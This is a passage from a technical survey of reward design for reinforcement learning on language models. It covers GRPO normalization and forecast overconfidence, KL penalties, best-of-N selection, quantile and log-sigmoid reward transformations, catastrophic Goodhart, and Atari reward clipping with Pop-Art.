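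4. The update therefore rewards forecasts as if the true probability were

p̃ = (p/σ₁) / (p/σ₁ + (1 − p)/σ₀).

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) likewise identifies the division as the only step in GRPO's advantage that changes the objective.

The false target p̃ depends on the policy's own forecasts. Suppose that they cluster closely around some value m. Near m, the log score changes at a rate of 1/m if the answer is yes and 1/(1 − m) if it is no, so σ₁ and σ₀ are in the ratio (1 − m) to m. Substituting this ratio gives

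p̃/(1 − p̃) = p/(1 − p) × m/(1 − m).

The target odds are the true odds multiplied by the odds the policy currently forecasts. If the true probability is 70%, the target is correctly 70% when forecasts are around 50%, but it rises to 84% once forecasts reach 70%. When forecasts reach 84%, the target is 93%, and when they reach 93%, it is 97%. Unless the true probability is exactly 50%, the target stays ahead of the forecasts until they reach the most extreme value the model can output. Bereket and Leskovec call this a positive feedback loop and demonstrate it by simulation.

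They also simulated the Brier score, which penalizes the squared difference between the forecast and the answer (1 for yes, 0 for no), and found the same bias. They suspected that it affects proper scoring rules in general but did not prove it. For closely clustered forecasts, the proof is short. If the true probability were m, a smooth proper rule would give its highest expected score to a forecast of m. The expected score's slope there must be zero, so m times the score's slope for a yes answer plus (1 − m) times its slope for a no answer equals zero. The sizes of the two slopes are therefore in the ratio (1 − m) to m, as with the log score, which gives the same formula for the target.

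A pure rank transform would push forecasts toward the extremes even sooner. If the true probability is 70%, the higher of any two forecasts scores better 70% of the time. The order of the scores therefore shows only which side of 50% the true probability is on, not how far from 50% the forecast should be.

### A larger test and a correction

*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on a much larger model and a more realistic task. The model, GLM-4.5-Air, has 106 billion parameters and was trained to search news articles and forecast real events from the prediction market Polymarket. Many questions had more than two possible outcomes. There were two pairs of training runs, one with the Brier score as the reward and the other with the log score. Within each pair, the runs differed only in whether GRPO divided by the standard deviation.

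The division made forecasts worse in both pairs of runs. Under the Brier reward, the final Brier score on held-out events (lower is better) was 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it. Under the log reward, it was 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without it. Giving every outcome the same probability scores 0.771, and the model scored 0.731 before training, so training with the division made the model worse.

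Invalid answers got the worst possible score. They account for part of the gap in the first pair, where 121 of 3,188 forecasts were invalid with the division and 3 without it. They can't explain the gap in the second pair, where the counts were 10 and 13. The gap also remained when Ye and colleagues compared only valid forecasts. As in the smaller experiments, accuracy did not differ significantly, and most of the damage was to calibration. The confidence intervals reflect variation between questions but not between repeated training runs.

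Ye and colleagues also correct the theory by proving that, for any number of outcomes, when groups are very large, the division changes the target probability of outcome k from q(k) to a value proportional to q(k)/σₖ, where σₖ is the standard deviation of the group's scores if k happens. (This omits the small constant that GRPO adds to the denominator.) The target stays correct only if all the standard deviations are equal. Otherwise, the distortion can sharpen the forecast, flatten it, or move probability from one outcome to another. The forecast is certain to be overconfident when more probable outcomes have smaller standard deviations. Their models did become overconfident, but the theorem doesn't imply that every model will.

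Even with two outcomes, the target can be too cautious for a while. If the true probability is 70% and the forecasts cluster around 30%, the formula for the odds gives a target of 50%. As the forecasts rise toward the target, the target itself rises past 70%.

The theorem assumes that all forecasts in a group are based on the same evidence. In Ye and colleagues' training runs, each agent did its own searches, so the theorem applies only approximately.

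Other teams also leave out the division. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) does so to preserve the scoring rule's incentives. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained models to report their own confidence and found that leaving out the division worked better.

### When scores are deterministic

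Defenders of ranking can reply that most language-model training involves no random outcomes of this kind. Bereket and Leskovec themselves note that current research mostly uses tasks whose answers are definitely right or wrong. A program that compares a mathematical answer with a fixed solution always gives the same response the same score, and so does a reward model whose only inputs are the prompt and the response. In both cases, ranking results is the same as ranking actions, and the convergence theorems for ordering apply.

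The reply also covers some random scores. Suppose that a test suite sometimes fails correct code, but every result is a pass or a fail. If responses A and B pass with probabilities p_A and p_B, A's chance of beating B minus B's chance of beating A is

p_A(1 − p_B) − p_B(1 − p_A) = p_A − p_B,

which is exactly the difference in their expected rewards. With only two possible results, pairwise ranking and averaging always agree.

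Both cases are examples of stochastic dominance. One action dominates another if, for every threshold, it is at least as likely to score above it. The dominating action then has at least as high an expected reward under every order-preserving change to the scores. If neither action dominates, some order-preserving change reverses which one has the higher expected reward. In the first example, A is more likely than B to score above 0, but B is more likely to score above −1, so neither dominates.

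Even with deterministic scoring, the reward for a response can be random given the prompt if the prompt leaves out information that determines the score. In Bereket and Leskovec's first experiment, every synthetic question had a fixed answer in the dataset, but the model was given only the category, so the answer was random given the prompt. The same is true when a model forecasts an event that has already happened but can't look up the outcome.

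Search results, users and software can respond differently to the same step by an agent. Even when nothing outside the model is random, the policy's own later choices are. Suppose a coding agent begins a task by choosing between a risky rewrite and a careful patch. Each complete transcript may have a fixed score, but the rewrite sometimes succeeds and sometimes destroys data, depending on what the agent writes next. A tabular policy over whole transcripts could learn to produce only the successful rewrites, but a neural network also learns a general tendency to rewrite or to patch. If nine in ten rewrites score 1, the tenth scores −100 and every patch scores 0, ranking the transcripts in pairs pushes that tendency toward rewriting.

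## The penalty for leaving the starting model

Suppose that scores are deterministic and rank the responses correctly, and that each prompt has its own parameters. Without a penalty, the policy converges to always giving the top-ranked response, whatever the gaps between scores. With a KL penalty, it settles somewhere between the starting model and a policy that always gives that response, and the gaps help determine where.

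### Where training stops

For one prompt, training with the penalty maximizes

J = Σ π(a) r(a) − β Σ π(a) log( π(a) / π_ref(a) ),

where π_ref is the reference policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the maximum, define the distribution

π\*(a) = π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β).

Taking logarithms gives r(a) = β log(π\*(a)/π_ref(a)) + β log Z, which is also the source of DPO's implicit reward. Substituting this into J leaves

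J = β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is zero when π equals π\* and negative otherwise. The optimum is therefore π\*, where each response's probability is its reference probability times exp(r(a)/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

A policy gradient moves toward this optimum because the penalty changes the scores as the policy moves. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) explains that PPO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward. Response a then effectively scores r(a) − β log(π(a)/π_ref(a)), which falls as the response becomes more likely. At π\*, every response has the same effective score, β log Z, so all advantages are zero.

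The ratio of any two final probabilities is

π\*(a)/π\*(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

Only the reward gap divided by β matters, so reward scale and β act as one setting. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, and adding a constant to every reward has no effect. The size of the gap now matters even when a checker only marks answers right or wrong. If a model starts out 10% correct and β is 0.5, it ends at 45% when a correct answer earns 1 and at 86% when it earns 2.

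Many developers of reasoning models leave out the penalty, but this removes the dependence on reward gaps only if training runs to convergence. For a tabular policy, t steps of the natural policy gradient multiply each starting probability by exp(ηt r(a)) and rescale, which is the formula for π\* with β = 1/(ηt). Stopping after t steps therefore gives the same policy as a penalty of that strength, so the size of the reward gaps affects the final policy in a short run and not just the path taken to reach it, as in a long run.

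### The three responses with a penalty

Suppose the starting model gives the best response 1% of the time, the middle one 9% and the worst one 90%, and β is 0.5.

| | Best | Middle | Worst | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Optimum for true rewards (1, 0.9, 0) | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Optimum for proxy rewards (1, 0.1, 0) | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.16 |

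The true rewards and the proxy both multiply the odds of the best response against the worst by exp(2), or 7.4. The true rewards also multiply the middle response's odds against the worst by 6, but the proxy multiplies them by only 1.2. The best response is too rare in the starting model to make up for this smaller increase in the middle response's odds. Longer training only brings the policy closer to an expected true reward of 0.16.

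Part of the shortfall arises because the proxy moves the policy less. The optimal policy under the proxy has a KL divergence of 0.08 from the starting model, compared with 0.33 under the true rewards. Lowering β to about 0.33 for the proxy makes the divergences equal and raises the expected true reward to 0.25. The rest of the shortfall comes from the relative spacing of the proxy's rewards, which changing β cannot correct.

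When the penalty is weak, training on the proxy can produce a higher expected true reward than training on the true rewards. At β = 0.1, the policy trained on the proxy gives the best response 99% of the time and earns 0.996, while the policy trained on the true rewards mostly gives the middle response and earns 0.92. But the proxy-trained policy has nearly twice the divergence from the starting model, 4.5 against 2.4. For any given divergence, the highest expected true reward comes from training on the true rewards with a suitable β. If the penalty represents real harm, such as lost abilities, the proxy-trained policy diverges too far here. If the penalty is only a tool for stabilizing training, the developer may not mind the extra divergence.

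### Best-of-N selection

Best-of-N selection keeps the highest-scoring of N responses from a fixed model, so only the order of the scores matters. A reward model that orders every pair correctly is therefore optimal for best-of-N, whatever the gaps between its scores, because the highest-scoring response is always the best of the N.

Let q(y) be the quantile of response y, the probability that a random response from the model scores lower. If there are no ties, y wins when the other N − 1 draws all score below it. That has probability q(y)^(N−1), and any of the N draws could be y, so best-of-N returns y with probability density

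N · π_ref(y) · q(y)^(N−1).

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, use this formula to analyze models that will later run with best-of-N.

In the three-response example, where draws can tie, best-of-N with N = 5 returns the worst response only if all five draws are the worst one, which has probability 0.9⁵ = 0.59. It returns the middle one with probability 0.99⁵ − 0.9⁵ = 0.36 and the best one with probability 0.05. The expected true reward is 0.37 with either set of scores, the same as for penalized training on the true rewards.

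That match is a coincidence. If the middle response were really worth 0.1, best-of-5 would return the same mixture and earn only 0.09. Penalized training on the correct scores could earn 0.18 with the same divergence by shifting more probability to the best response. Best-of-N can't make this adjustment because it doesn't take into account how much the middle response is worth.

Best-of-N implies a particular spacing of rewards. Replacing the reward with log q(y) and setting β = 1/(N − 1) in the formula for π\* gives π_ref(y) q(y)^(N−1) / Z, which is exactly the best-of-N distribution. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Garbacea and Veitch, 2024) likewise describes best-of-N as essentially the policy that RLHF would learn from a particular monotone transformation of the reward. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy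 to match the best-of-N distribution, so that the policy needs only one sample per answer.

*Sample, Don't Search* (2025) instead approximates best-of-N as penalized training on the raw reward, with an effective β proportional to the reward's standard deviation. Doubling all scores therefore doubles β and leaves the policy unchanged. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that the two methods become equivalent for very long sequences if N grows exponentially with length. Both results need strong assumptions. Without them, the methods can differ a lot, as in the three-response example, where one proxy score is far off.

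Researchers often compare the methods at equal KL divergence, and many have assumed that best-of-N's divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that this formula is only an upper bound. For best-of-5, the formula gives 0.81, while the actual divergence in the example is 0.33.

### When the ranking has mistakes

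Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, study best-of-N with a reward model that misorders some pairs. They judge a policy by its win rate, the probability that its response has a higher true reward than one from the starting model, with ties counting half. If ε is the share of pairs from the starting model that the reward model gets wrong, best-of-N's win rate falls short of any chosen comparison policy by at most a constant times

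N ε log(1/ε) + (a term that shrinks as N grows).

The first term accounts for the risk that the sample includes a bad response with a high score, which is more likely in a larger sample. The second term is there because a small sample may not contain a good response. With the best choice of N, no other method that only samples and scores responses can improve on this worst-case guarantee by more than a logarithmic factor.

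Expected reward has no such guarantee. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a true reward of −1,000 but gets the top score, and all other responses have true rewards between 0 and 1 and are ordered correctly. Only about 0.2% of pairs are misordered, yet best-of-100 returns the −1,000 response 9.5% of the time. This lowers the expected reward by about 95, although the win rate falls by less than ten percentage points.

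Sriraman and Block also propose a variant that returns a random response from the top 1/M of the sample. In this example, with M = 10, it returns the terrible response about 1% of the time, however large the sample. The variant still uses only the order of the rewards, but its guarantee no longer worsens as N grows.

### Designing the gaps

If the gaps affect the result, a developer can choose them deliberately. An influential early method comes from Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They call a response good if people would prefer it to a reference response, and aim for a policy that multiplies each response's starting probability by its probability of being good, raised to the power 1/β. Comparing this goal with the formula for π\* shows that the reward should be the logarithm of that probability. Under the Bradley–Terry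 model, this is

u(y) = log σ( r(y) − r(reference) ),

where σ is the logistic function.

The transformation barely changes the gaps between scores well below the reference and shrinks those above it. Suppose people prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, training on raw Bradley–Terry scores multiplies the second response's odds relative to the first by 10, while training on the transformed scores multiplies them by only 1.01. The smaller change seems more sensible because a reward model probably can't distinguish two such responses reliably.

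Wang and colleagues tested the method with PPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The reference for harmlessness was a canned refusal, and the reference for helpfulness was the estimated 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on the same prompt. Transformed rewards gave better results than raw ones at every level of KL divergence, as measured by two separate evaluator models. The models trained on transformed rewards also relied less on shortcuts, such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to consult a professional.

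Subtracting the reference score alone made no difference, as expected from the formula for π\*. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting the reference score made results worse. Bradley–Terry training determines scores only up to a constant for each prompt, so without a reference the log-sigmoid bends at an arbitrary point.

The transformation also matters when a developer combines two goals, because it preserves the order of responses on each goal but can change the order of their total scores. Suppose one response beats its reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw scores have the same sum, but the transformed scores favor the balanced response by a factor of 1.8 at β = 1.

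### Quantiles as rewards

Later methods replace each score with its quantile under the starting model. Balashankar and colleagues define this calibrated reward as the probability that a response scores higher than a random response from the starting model, counting ties as half. The calibrated reward stays the same under any strictly increasing change to the original scores. If there are no ties, the starting model's calibrated rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, so β has the same meaning for every prompt and reward model.

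A response's quantile under the fixed starting model stays the same throughout training, unlike a rank in an evolution strategy, so the objective doesn't change.

A policy's win rate against the starting model is its average calibrated reward, so for the common goal of maximizing win rate minus a KL penalty, the correct reward is the quantile itself. The log-quantile reward that corresponds to best-of-N does almost as well. Without ties, best-of-5 has a win rate of 83.3%, and the highest possible at the same KL divergence is 83.6%.

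However, win rate ignores how much better the winner is. In the brevity example, if the starting model gives brief and thorough answers equally often, the calibrated rewards are 0.75 and 0.25 on every prompt. These have the same effect as the win-or-lose labels, so a model with one shared setting again learns to be brief.

Balashankar and colleagues estimate quantiles from 100 sampled responses per prompt, then transform them to suit how people will use the model. For best-of-4, they use exp(10q), which widens the gaps near the top. For harmlessness, they use −exp(−10q), which widens the gaps near the bottom, because someone trying to get a harmful answer may sample repeatedly and keep the worst one. With PPO, the first kind of transformation improved best-of-4 win rates by up to 3% on helpfulness and 8% on summarization over the best earlier method. The second kind improved results against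 repeated sampling by up to 5%. Neither transformation changes the order of the responses, so these gains depended on choosing gaps that fit the goal.

Matrenok and colleagues use quantiles for a different reason, which is to avoid estimating Z. Fitting a policy directly to the formula for π\* requires Z, which is very hard to estimate from raw scores. If scores follow a standard normal distribution and β is 0.1, they calculate that a reasonable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. Quantile rewards without ties make Z equal to β(exp(1/β) − 1) on every prompt. Their method, QRPO, can therefore train on single responses by regression, with no policy gradient.

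On LeetCode programming problems, QRPO raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average share of passed tests from 20.9% to 32.7%. DPO reached 30.2%, and REBEL, which fits the raw reward gaps between pairs of responses, reached 26.1%. QRPO learns from single responses rather than pairs, so its lead over REBEL can't be attributed solely to using quantiles instead of raw gaps.

Matrenok and colleagues trained QRPO's best chat models with surprisingly little information about reward spacing, using only one reference response per prompt on one dataset and three on the other. With a single reference response, the estimated quantile is 1 if the training response scores at least as high as the reference and 0 otherwise. They also prove that, for a class of increasing transformations of the quantile, the optimum is nearly the same when β is small enough. In early experiments, though, the log-quantile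 did slightly worse than the plain quantile, perhaps because training doesn't fully reach the optimum.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Developers use a KL penalty partly to limit the damage from errors in the reward model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail when very large errors are not rare enough. The proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. If U is heavy-tailed under the starting model, a policy can have an arbitrarily high expected proxy reward while its KL divergence from that model is arbitrarily close to zero.

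A policy can copy the starting model almost all the time but occasionally produce a response with an enormous score. If the starting model's probability of scoring above t is 1/t³, it scores above 1,000 once in a billion responses. Producing such scores in 1% of responses adds more than 10 to the expected score, at a divergence of only 0.15 from the starting model. Producing scores above one million once in 100,000 responses also adds more than 10, at a divergence of 0.0003. If the starting model's probability of exceeding t were instead exp(−t), producing scores above 1,000 in 1% of responses would require a divergence of about 9.9.

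If V itself is light-tailed, a policy this close to the starting model can gain almost no true reward. Kwa and colleagues call the result catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The formula for π\* fails in this case because Z is infinite. The theorem shows that such policies exist but not that training would reach them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both the reward and the divergence would grow without limit.

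They also prove that if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the expected true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero. The reason is easiest to see when Z stays finite. Since exp(U/β) = exp(V/β) exp(X/β) and V and X are independent, the error factor cancels when we calculate the distribution of V. The optimum then has the same expected true reward as it would if we trained on V directly, even though the errors put many responses in the wrong order.

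Bounded rewards rule out the catastrophic case as the theorem states it. If scores lie between 0 and 1, as quantiles do, a divergence of 0.0003 can raise the expected score by at most 0.012. The log-sigmoid transformation has no lower limit but can't exceed zero, so it also removes the heavy upper tail. However, after either transformation, U is no longer the sum of true reward and independent error, so the cancellation doesn't apply. Bounding can also distort a goal that has extreme values. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that would have no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses.

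Bounded rewards also don't make the highest-scoring responses good. In another theorem, Kwa and colleagues select only responses whose score U is above a threshold. If the error in U is independent of the true reward V and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of the selected responses returns to the starting model's average as the threshold rises. Replacing scores with quantiles doesn't change this result, because selecting the top scorers depends only on the order of the scores.

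Existing reward models may not have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from a Llama model with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and the scores looked roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores and found one that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. Producing it 1% of the time would raise the average by only about 0.02, at a divergence of 13 from the starting model. But in earlier experiments by other researchers, true reward eventually fell as training optimized a proxy. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors in practice are not independent of true reward, so light tails alone don't make the penalty a reliable safeguard.

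## Clipping, scaling and normalizing rewards

Researchers adjusted rewards long before they used them to train language models. In 2015, a team at DeepMind showed that the deep Q-network (DQN) algorithm could learn dozens of Atari video games with the same training settings. Scores in these games vary widely in scale. Winning a point in Pong adds 1, while eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can add 1,600, so a step size that suits one game may be far too large for another. The team therefore clipped the rewards, replacing everything above 1 with 1 and everything below −1 with −1.

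DQN is not a policy-gradient method. It learns to predict the total future reward of each action and usually picks the action with the highest prediction. But clipping changes the reward itself, so it affects any algorithm that learns from that reward.

### What clipping did to Atari games

Clipping can make unequal rewards equal, but it never reverses their order. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet worth 25 points and a ghost worth 1,600 both become 1. Because rewards add up over a game, a tie between single rewards can reverse the order of whole strategies. Ten pellets are worth 250 points to the ghost's 1,600, but after clipping they are worth 10 and the ghost 1. Scoring the ghost 1.1 instead would put every reward in the right order, but ten pellets would still be worth more than the ghost.

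In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) describe clipped training as optimizing how often rewards arrive instead of their sum. Their alternative, Pop-Art, leaves the rewards alone and rescales the numbers that the network has to predict. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of these targets and trains the network on (target − μ)/σ. This is a positive affine transformation, so the gaps keep their relative sizes. Whenever μ and σ change, Pop-Art also corrects the weights w and the bias b of the network's last layer:

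w ← (σ_old / σ_new) w,  b ← (σ_old b + μ_old − μ_new) / σ_new.

The predictions, converted back to points, then stay exactly as they were, so rescaling doesn't undo what the network has learned.

Without clipping, the typical size of the gradient differed between games by a factor of more than a million. Clipping reduced the factor to almost 10,000, and Pop-Art reduced it to less than 100. (These figures leave out the most extreme 5% of games.)

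On 57 games, van Hasselt and colleagues compared an improved version of DQN trained on clipped rewards with the same algorithm trained on actual rewards with Pop-Art. These are some of the final scores:

| Game | Clipped rewards | Actual rewards with Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| Gopher | 14,841 | 56,218 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,711 | 4,964 |
| Pong | 20.9 | 20.6 |
| Time Pilot | 8,339 | 4,870 |
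| Video Pinball | 309,942 | 56,287 |
| Star Gunner | 60,142 | 589 |

Results in Pong hardly changed because its rewards already lie between −1 and 1. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent with clipped rewards valued ghosts no more than pellets, while the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earns many points and leads to the next level. The clipped agent shot at anything that moved and scored more in the long run. Both agents heavily discounted rewards more than a dozen or so seconds away, so the Pop-Art agent could not take into account how reaching a harder level would reduce its later rewards. Correct gaps between immediate rewards don't guarantee a better result if the algorithm gives too little weight to later ones.

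Pop-Art did at least as well on 32 of the 57 games. The median difference, measured relative to a human player, was only +0.4%, but the mean was +34% because scores on a few games improved enormously.

*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained a single agent on all 57 Atari games with a policy-gradient method. With Pop-Art, the agent's median score was 101% of human performance when trained on actual rewards and 110% when trained on clipped ones. Without it, the median was close to zero with actual rewards and barely 60% with clipped ones. Clipping therefore still gave slightly better results after Pop-Art had solved the problem of scale. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) suggests this is because collecting many rewards, regardless of their size, happens to suit the way designers built many Atari games.

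*Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes several later Atari agents that compress the predicted values instead. They use an increasing function that shrinks large values more than small ones, and undo the compression before adding a new reward, so a ghost is still worth more than ten pellets. But when outcomes are random, these agents average compressed values, which gives rare large rewards too little weight.

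### Three things an adjustment can change

Adjusting a language model's rewards can change the order of responses to a prompt, the relative spacing of their scores, or how much one prompt counts compared with another.

| Adjustment | Order within a prompt | Relative spacing within a prompt | Relative weight between prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying all rewards by one positive constant | Kept | Kept | Kept |
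| Clipping | Ties beyond the limits | Lost beyond the limits | Can fall for prompts with large gaps |
| Standardizing over the whole batch | Kept | Kept | Kept within the batch |
| Standardizing within each group | Kept | Kept | Lost |
| Ranking within each group | Kept | Replaced by the designer's | Lost |

Multiplying all rewards by a constant preserves everything in the table, but it can still ruin training if the step size stays the same. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) trained A2C, a policy-gradient method that uses a second network to estimate the baseline, on a simple game. Multiplying the rewards by 1,000 reduced A2C's score from 0.993 to 0.002, but with Pop-Art added, it scored 0.996 at that scale. Both versions failed when the rewards were divided by 1,000. Networks that predict rewards are especially sensitive to scale. Doubling the targets eventually doubles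 both the prediction errors and the weights in the last layer. Updates to earlier layers are proportional to the product of the two, so they quadruple.

Batch standardization divides the rewards for all prompts by the same number. GRPO instead divides each group's rewards by that group's own standard deviation, which erases differences in scale between prompts. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from image generation. One group of images scores 0.36, 0.37, 0.38 and 0.39, and another scores 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369. The gaps in the first group are ten times as large, but both groups get the same advantages, from −1.34 to +1.34.

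Standardizing rewards within each group can undo the benefit of a reward with the right gaps. In the brevity example, a brief answer loses 10 on the dosage question and gains 1 on each of the two casual questions. If the model answers briefly half the time, standardizing each group turns all three gaps into 2. The two casual questions together then outweigh the dosage question, and the model learns to be brief everywhere. GRPO in effect replaces the true rewards with the win-or-lose labels that led to the worst available policy. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch would keep the ten-to-one ratio between the gaps.

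### Right-or-wrong rewards

Standardization keeps only the order of the rewards when a group has two responses, as in the gamble and the forecasts. In larger groups it also keeps their relative spacing, but it can still produce overconfident forecasts when the scores depend on random outcomes.

If a checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, there is no relative spacing to lose, and dividing by the standard deviation changes only how much weight each prompt gets. When a share p of a group's answers is right, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is largest when half the answers are right and shrinks as the group approaches all right or all wrong.

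| | Half the answers right | 95% of the answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Advantage of a right answer before division | +0.50 | +0.05 |
| Advantage of a right answer after division | +1.00 | +0.23 |
| Advantage of a wrong answer before division | −0.50 | −0.95 |
| Advantage of a wrong answer after division | −1.00 | −4.36 |
| Factor by which division multiplies both | 2.0 | 4.6 |

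The easier prompt therefore gains 2.3 times as much weight from the division. A prompt with a 5% success rate gains the same amount. If a group's answers are all right or all wrong, the standard deviation is zero. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* points out that GRPO divides by the standard deviation, Dr. GRPO doesn't, and DAPO discards the groups in which it is zero.

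The extra weight changes what training aims for. Without the division, the average update for a prompt points along ∇p, the gradient of its success rate, so training raises the average success rate. With the division and large groups, the update becomes

∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇( 2 arcsin √p ).

Training then maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p. On this scale, raising one prompt's success rate from 95% to 100% adds 0.45, while lowering another's from 55% to 45% subtracts only 0.20. If shared weights tie these two changes together, making both increases GRPO's objective even though the average success rate falls.

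Typical groups are too small for division by the standard deviation to have its full effect. At a success rate of 95%, all the answers in a group of eight are correct 66% of the time, and such a group has no influence. If one answer is wrong, the group's standard deviation is 0.33, compared with 0.22 for a very large group. On average over all possible groups of eight, the division multiplies the easy prompt's weight by a factor only about 1.3 times as large as for the prompt with a 50% success rate.

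Dividing by the standard deviation can also help. Suppose that a single parameter controls the success rate p through a logistic function. The raw gradient is then p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a success rate of 50% and 0.05 at 95%, so progress on the easy prompt is slow. The division changes these values to 0.50 and 0.22, so the easy prompt still gets the smaller update, but the difference is less extreme. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) similarly defends the division as a step size that adapts to each prompt.

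The same paper describes a variant that samples prompts in proportion to their estimated standard deviations, so it rarely uses computation on prompts the model almost always solves or almost always fails. Dividing each update by the standard deviation then has a second justification, which is that it cancels the effect of the uneven sampling. A prompt with half the standard deviation is sampled half as often, but its updates are scaled up twice as much, so training again optimizes the average success rate.

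### Training with and without the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case against the division in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They call the extra weight on very easy and very hard questions a difficulty bias. They also object to GRPO dividing each response's contribution by its length. If two wrong answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens have the same advantage, each token of the longer one is penalized only a tenth as much. Among right answers, shorter ones get a stronger push per token. The model thus learns to make its right answers shorter and its wrong answers longer, although the rewards don't depend on length.

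Their method, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), removes both divisions. They compared it with GRPO by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics questions with right-or-wrong rewards. With GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had stopped rising quickly. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers on five benchmarks much shorter, while accuracy stayed about the same. This supports their account of the length bias, but it is weak evidence about the effect of dividing by the standard deviation, because they removed both divisions at once.

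In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), from Alibaba and several universities, ran a larger comparison that tested more of these choices separately. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on easy and hard mathematics problems, with eight responses per prompt, and tested them on six benchmarks. On the easy problems, the model's responses soon became nearly alike, and the standard deviation of the rewards fell sharply. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation then made training more stable and the model more accurate. On the hard problems, the standard deviation stayed high and the division made little difference.

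The researchers compare the trouble on easy problems to the difficulty bias. But the standard deviation they removed was computed over the whole batch, and a divisor that all prompts share can't give one prompt in the batch more weight than another. Their other explanation, that dividing by a tiny number makes the updates too large, is more likely. The experiment is therefore evidence about overall scale, not about the weight of individual prompts.

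Their other results favor some normalization. Standardizing within groups worked reliably at every reward scale they tried, while standardizing over the batch was more stable when rewards were large. The most robust combination subtracted the group's mean and divided by the batch's standard deviation. It also keeps the relative weights of prompts within a batch, so it would have handled the brevity example correctly. This combination outperformed GRPO and DAPO when used with a change in how the loss treats long responses.

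Two other comparisons suggest that whether to use the division often matters little for right-or-wrong rewards. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a model with about 1 billion parameters was trained for 80 steps on grade-school mathematics. Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% accuracy in two runs, and standard GRPO reached 52.6%. Dr. GRPO's average lead was smaller than the difference between its two runs. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) also found little effect when rewards were sparse and free of noise, but better results without the division when a reward model gave noisy, closely spaced scores.

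### Adding rewards before standardizing

Developers often combine several goals in one reward. For example, they may subtract a length penalty from the reward for a correct answer to discourage needlessly long answers. Standardizing the total can then turn a tiny penalty into a strong one.

Suppose a right answer scores 1 and each token subtracts 0.0001. Four right answers with 100, 110, 120 and 130 tokens score 0.990, 0.989, 0.988 and 0.987. GRPO converts these scores into advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The longest answer is correct and only 30 tokens longer than the shortest, but training pushes it down harder than it would push down a wrong answer in a group where half the answers are right. Lowering the penalty to 0.000001 per token would not change the advantages, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor.

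Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Overthinker's DIET*, derive the general formula. Let α be the weight that the developer gives to the penalty, σ_o the standard deviation of the correctness rewards in a group, and σ_p that of the penalties. If correctness and length are roughly independent within the group, standardization multiplies the penalty by

α / √(σ_o² + α² σ_p²).

On prompts of medium difficulty, σ_o is large and the penalty has little effect. When the answers are all right or all wrong, σ_o is zero and the expression reduces to 1/σ_p, which doesn't depend on the developer's weight α. On a hard prompt that the model always gets wrong, training then rewards only brevity, so the model learns to give shorter wrong answers when it may need to reason for longer.

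Their remedy is to standardize the two parts separately and apply the weight afterward:

A = A_correctness − α A_penalty.

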